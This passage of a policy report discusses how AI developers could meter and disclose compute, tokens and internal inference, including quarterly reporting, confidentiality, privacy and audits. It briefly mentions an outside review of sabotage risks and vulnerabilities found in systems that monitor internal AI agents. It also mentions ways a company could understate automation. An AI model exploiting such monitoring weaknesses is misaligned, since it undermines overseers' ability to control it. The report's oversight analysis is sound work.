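In OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025, payments to Microsoft made up 55% of research and development spending. If those payments were all for compute, the capital share was at least 55%. A rising share could mean that AI systems are taking over work from researchers or that chips have become more expensive. If a company spends $6 billion on compute and $4 billion on everything else, a 50% increase in chip prices raises its capital share from 60% to 69%, even if the company doesn't change how it works. The paper suggests combining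 the two metrics to tell whether a company is spending more on inference or on training.

Both metrics detect automation only after it has happened, and they could miss the most important step. If AI systems did everything except choose the direction of research, automating that last task might speed up progress greatly while barely changing either number.

Charnock and colleagues propose a narrower figure, the share of internal inference that goes to models doing "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. But this share doesn't show how much internal inference there is, since a company could report 80% whether internal inference took 2% or 40% of its compute.

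### From bills to regulatory totals

Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor or control AI models while they are running. One counts the tokens in each request, and another counts cached and reasoning tokens separately. He rates both "currently deployable", which requires that a commercial version exists but not a complete regulatory system. The cloud services he examined already provide most of the necessary records.

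| Service | What its usage and billing records include |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | New input, tokens written to and read from the cache, output, and the reasoning part of output |
| OpenAI | Input, cached input, output, and the reasoning part of output |
| Google Vertex AI | Prompt tokens, total tokens and cached tokens |
| Amazon Bedrock | The model developer's counts, plus Amazon's own billing records |

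This evidence comes from keyword searches of the companies' documentation in May 2026. It is good evidence that the fields exist, but it doesn't show whether the numbers in them are accurate. Most of the ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave the same rating as the first for cached and reasoning tokens.

A regulator would need common definitions before adding these records together. Anthropic's input count leaves out tokens read from the cache, while OpenAI's includes them. In the earlier example of a programmer's follow-up question, with 50,000 cached tokens and 600 new ones, Anthropic's system would record 600 input tokens and OpenAI's would record 50,600. Both companies include reasoning tokens in the output count, so anyone who added the reasoning and output counts together would count the reasoning tokens twice.

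Customer bills also leave out usage by free users, most subscribers and the developer's own staff, so the company would have to add it from internal records. Resale can lead to double counting, because both Amazon and Anthropic may record the same tokens when Amazon sells access to Claude. China's national total may have the same problem. A regulator could avoid this by having whoever operates the model report the tokens and name the model's developer. The count would still omit models that people run on their own machines.

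To show how much compute the tokens took, the company would have to report the chip-hours each model used, or its number of active parameters. A national regulator might also want to know where the inference ran. Ansari points out that providers' records show which region handled a request, not which chips ran it.

None of the four services reports the energy used for each request, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as speculative. He expects the EU's data-centre rules to create a need for it, but a company can report a site's annual electricity use without breaking it down by request.

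### A minimal quarterly report

A useful report could be short. The example below is for a hypothetical company with one type of chip, and its percentages are shares of the quarter's chip-hours. A company with several types of chip would need to give the shares for each type.

| Line | Example | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment, with the number of chips | How much inference could the company run in an emergency? |
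| Training and experiments | 45% | How much compute is going into new models? |
| Generating training data and practice answers | 12% | Are the company's models teaching their successors? |
| Other internal inference | 8% | Are AI systems doing more of the company's own work? |
| Serving | 30% on average, 38% at the busiest hour | How many chips must keep running for customers? |
| Idle | 5% | How much spare capacity does the company keep? |
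| Tokens for customers | 400 trillion new input, 1,600 trillion cached input, 100 trillion output (60 trillion of it reasoning) | Are customers doing more with the models, or resending the same text? |
| Tokens for internal use | The same breakdown | Is internal use growing, or just the compute behind each token? |

Generated text has its own line because it is the hardest item to classify. Readers who count practice answers as training can add the 12% to the 45%, and those who want total inference can add it to the 8% and the 30%. If Anthropic reported the same lines, readers could see how it divided the compute spending that its filing doesn't explain.

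Reporting each type of token separately would prevent a misleading growth rate. Suppose the company's customers sent twice as many cached tokens the next quarter and nothing else changed. Total tokens would rise by 76%, from 2,100 trillion to 3,700 trillion. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating emissions from businesses' AI use, counts a new input token as 0.30 of an output token and a cached one as 0.05. With those weights, the total would rise by only 27%. The right weights vary between models, but readers with the separate counts can choose their own.

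Those businesses would benefit from better records too. Many subscriptions don't come with token counts, so the method has to convert message or subscriber counts into tokens, partly by assumption.

### Would disclosure reveal too much?

Companies have a good reason to keep some of these numbers secret. A competitor that saw a developer's training share jump might learn about a major new model months before its release. Chan and colleagues rate compute data as highly sensitive. Charnock and colleagues write that if one company revealed a large shift towards internal use, its competitors might feel pressure to automate their own research faster.

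Some companies have disclosed such figures, though. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite inference shares that Google and Meta once published. Those figures described past periods, which suggests that companies could compromise by reporting to regulators immediately and to the public a year later. If a company's capacity tripled every year, the published figure would be a third of its current capacity, so competitors would learn less about its present plans. The public would still get a much better figure than rough outside estimates like the one for Google DeepMind.

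A year is too long for anyone watching for automated research to wait for usage data. Token use in Google's internal developer tools grew sixfold in about two months, so regulators would need current numbers even if the public didn't get them.

Companies could also publish internal inference's share as a range, such as 5–10%, 10–20% or 20–40%. A rise from 6% to 30% would be obvious, but competitors wouldn't learn the exact share. However, the ranges would hide a near doubling from 21% to 39%.

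Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect confidential reports and combine them into industry totals. Totals hide each company's figure less well when only a few companies report. If there were two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With five, each would learn the combined figure for its four competitors, which might be revealing if one of them was much larger than the rest. Industry totals also can't show that a particular company has automated its research.

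Charnock and colleagues favour reporting the most sensitive details privately, to regulators or to outside experts who sign confidentiality agreements. They concede that companies would still risk regulators finding their practices concerning. But a regulator's ability to notice a problem is a reason for disclosure.

### Privacy and cost

Monitoring individual requests could expose what people ask an AI model. Ansari compares it to communications surveillance and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. This is a strong argument against giving regulators request logs, but it doesn't apply to the quarterly report, because the company can add up the tokens itself and send only the totals. A detailed breakdown could still reveal something about a customer that accounts for most of a region's traffic, so regulators should combine small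 categories. Staff privacy needs separate protection if a classifier reads internal chats.

Reporting should take large developers little effort because they already meter customers' tokens and plan their use of chips. Classifying internal work would take more, but a developer could classify a random sample of jobs instead of every one. Small developers may do much less metering and planning, and a minimum size for reporting would exempt them.

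### Can anyone check the figures?

Companies will never classify every job the same way. Reporting generated text on a separate line removes one large source of disagreement, and a company could publish its definitions and recalculate old figures whenever the definitions changed. Even if two companies' reports weren't fully comparable, the trend in each company's reports would still be useful.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention. It could label research agents as experiments, or have a subsidiary buy access to its models and count that use as serving. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging over the month before publication, but a company could delay its heaviest internal work until that month was over. Averaging over the whole quarter, and including every quarter, would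 make this harder.

An auditor could compare total capacity with electricity meters and cloud bills, which are hard to falsify consistently. Checking the categories would require access to the jobs. If an auditor examined 1,000 randomly chosen chip-hours and found 50 in the wrong category, the true error rate would probably be between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is accurate enough to catch a company that reports 8% internal inference when the true share is 30%, provided the auditor draws the sample and the company can't alter the logs first.

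Some outside reviewers have already had this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave METR, an AI evaluation organisation, internal documents and answered its questions for a review of sabotage risks. A METR staff member also spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. Both exercises suggest that a company can let outsiders examine sensitive systems without publishing everything they see, although neither was an audit of compute.

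How much auditors should publish is still in dispute. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 whose full title includes independent evaluation and reporting. It also cites an October Reuters report about a fight over what independent reviews of AI companies should make public. An auditor could immediately publish whether a company's confidential compute figures were accurate, and the company could release the figures a year later.
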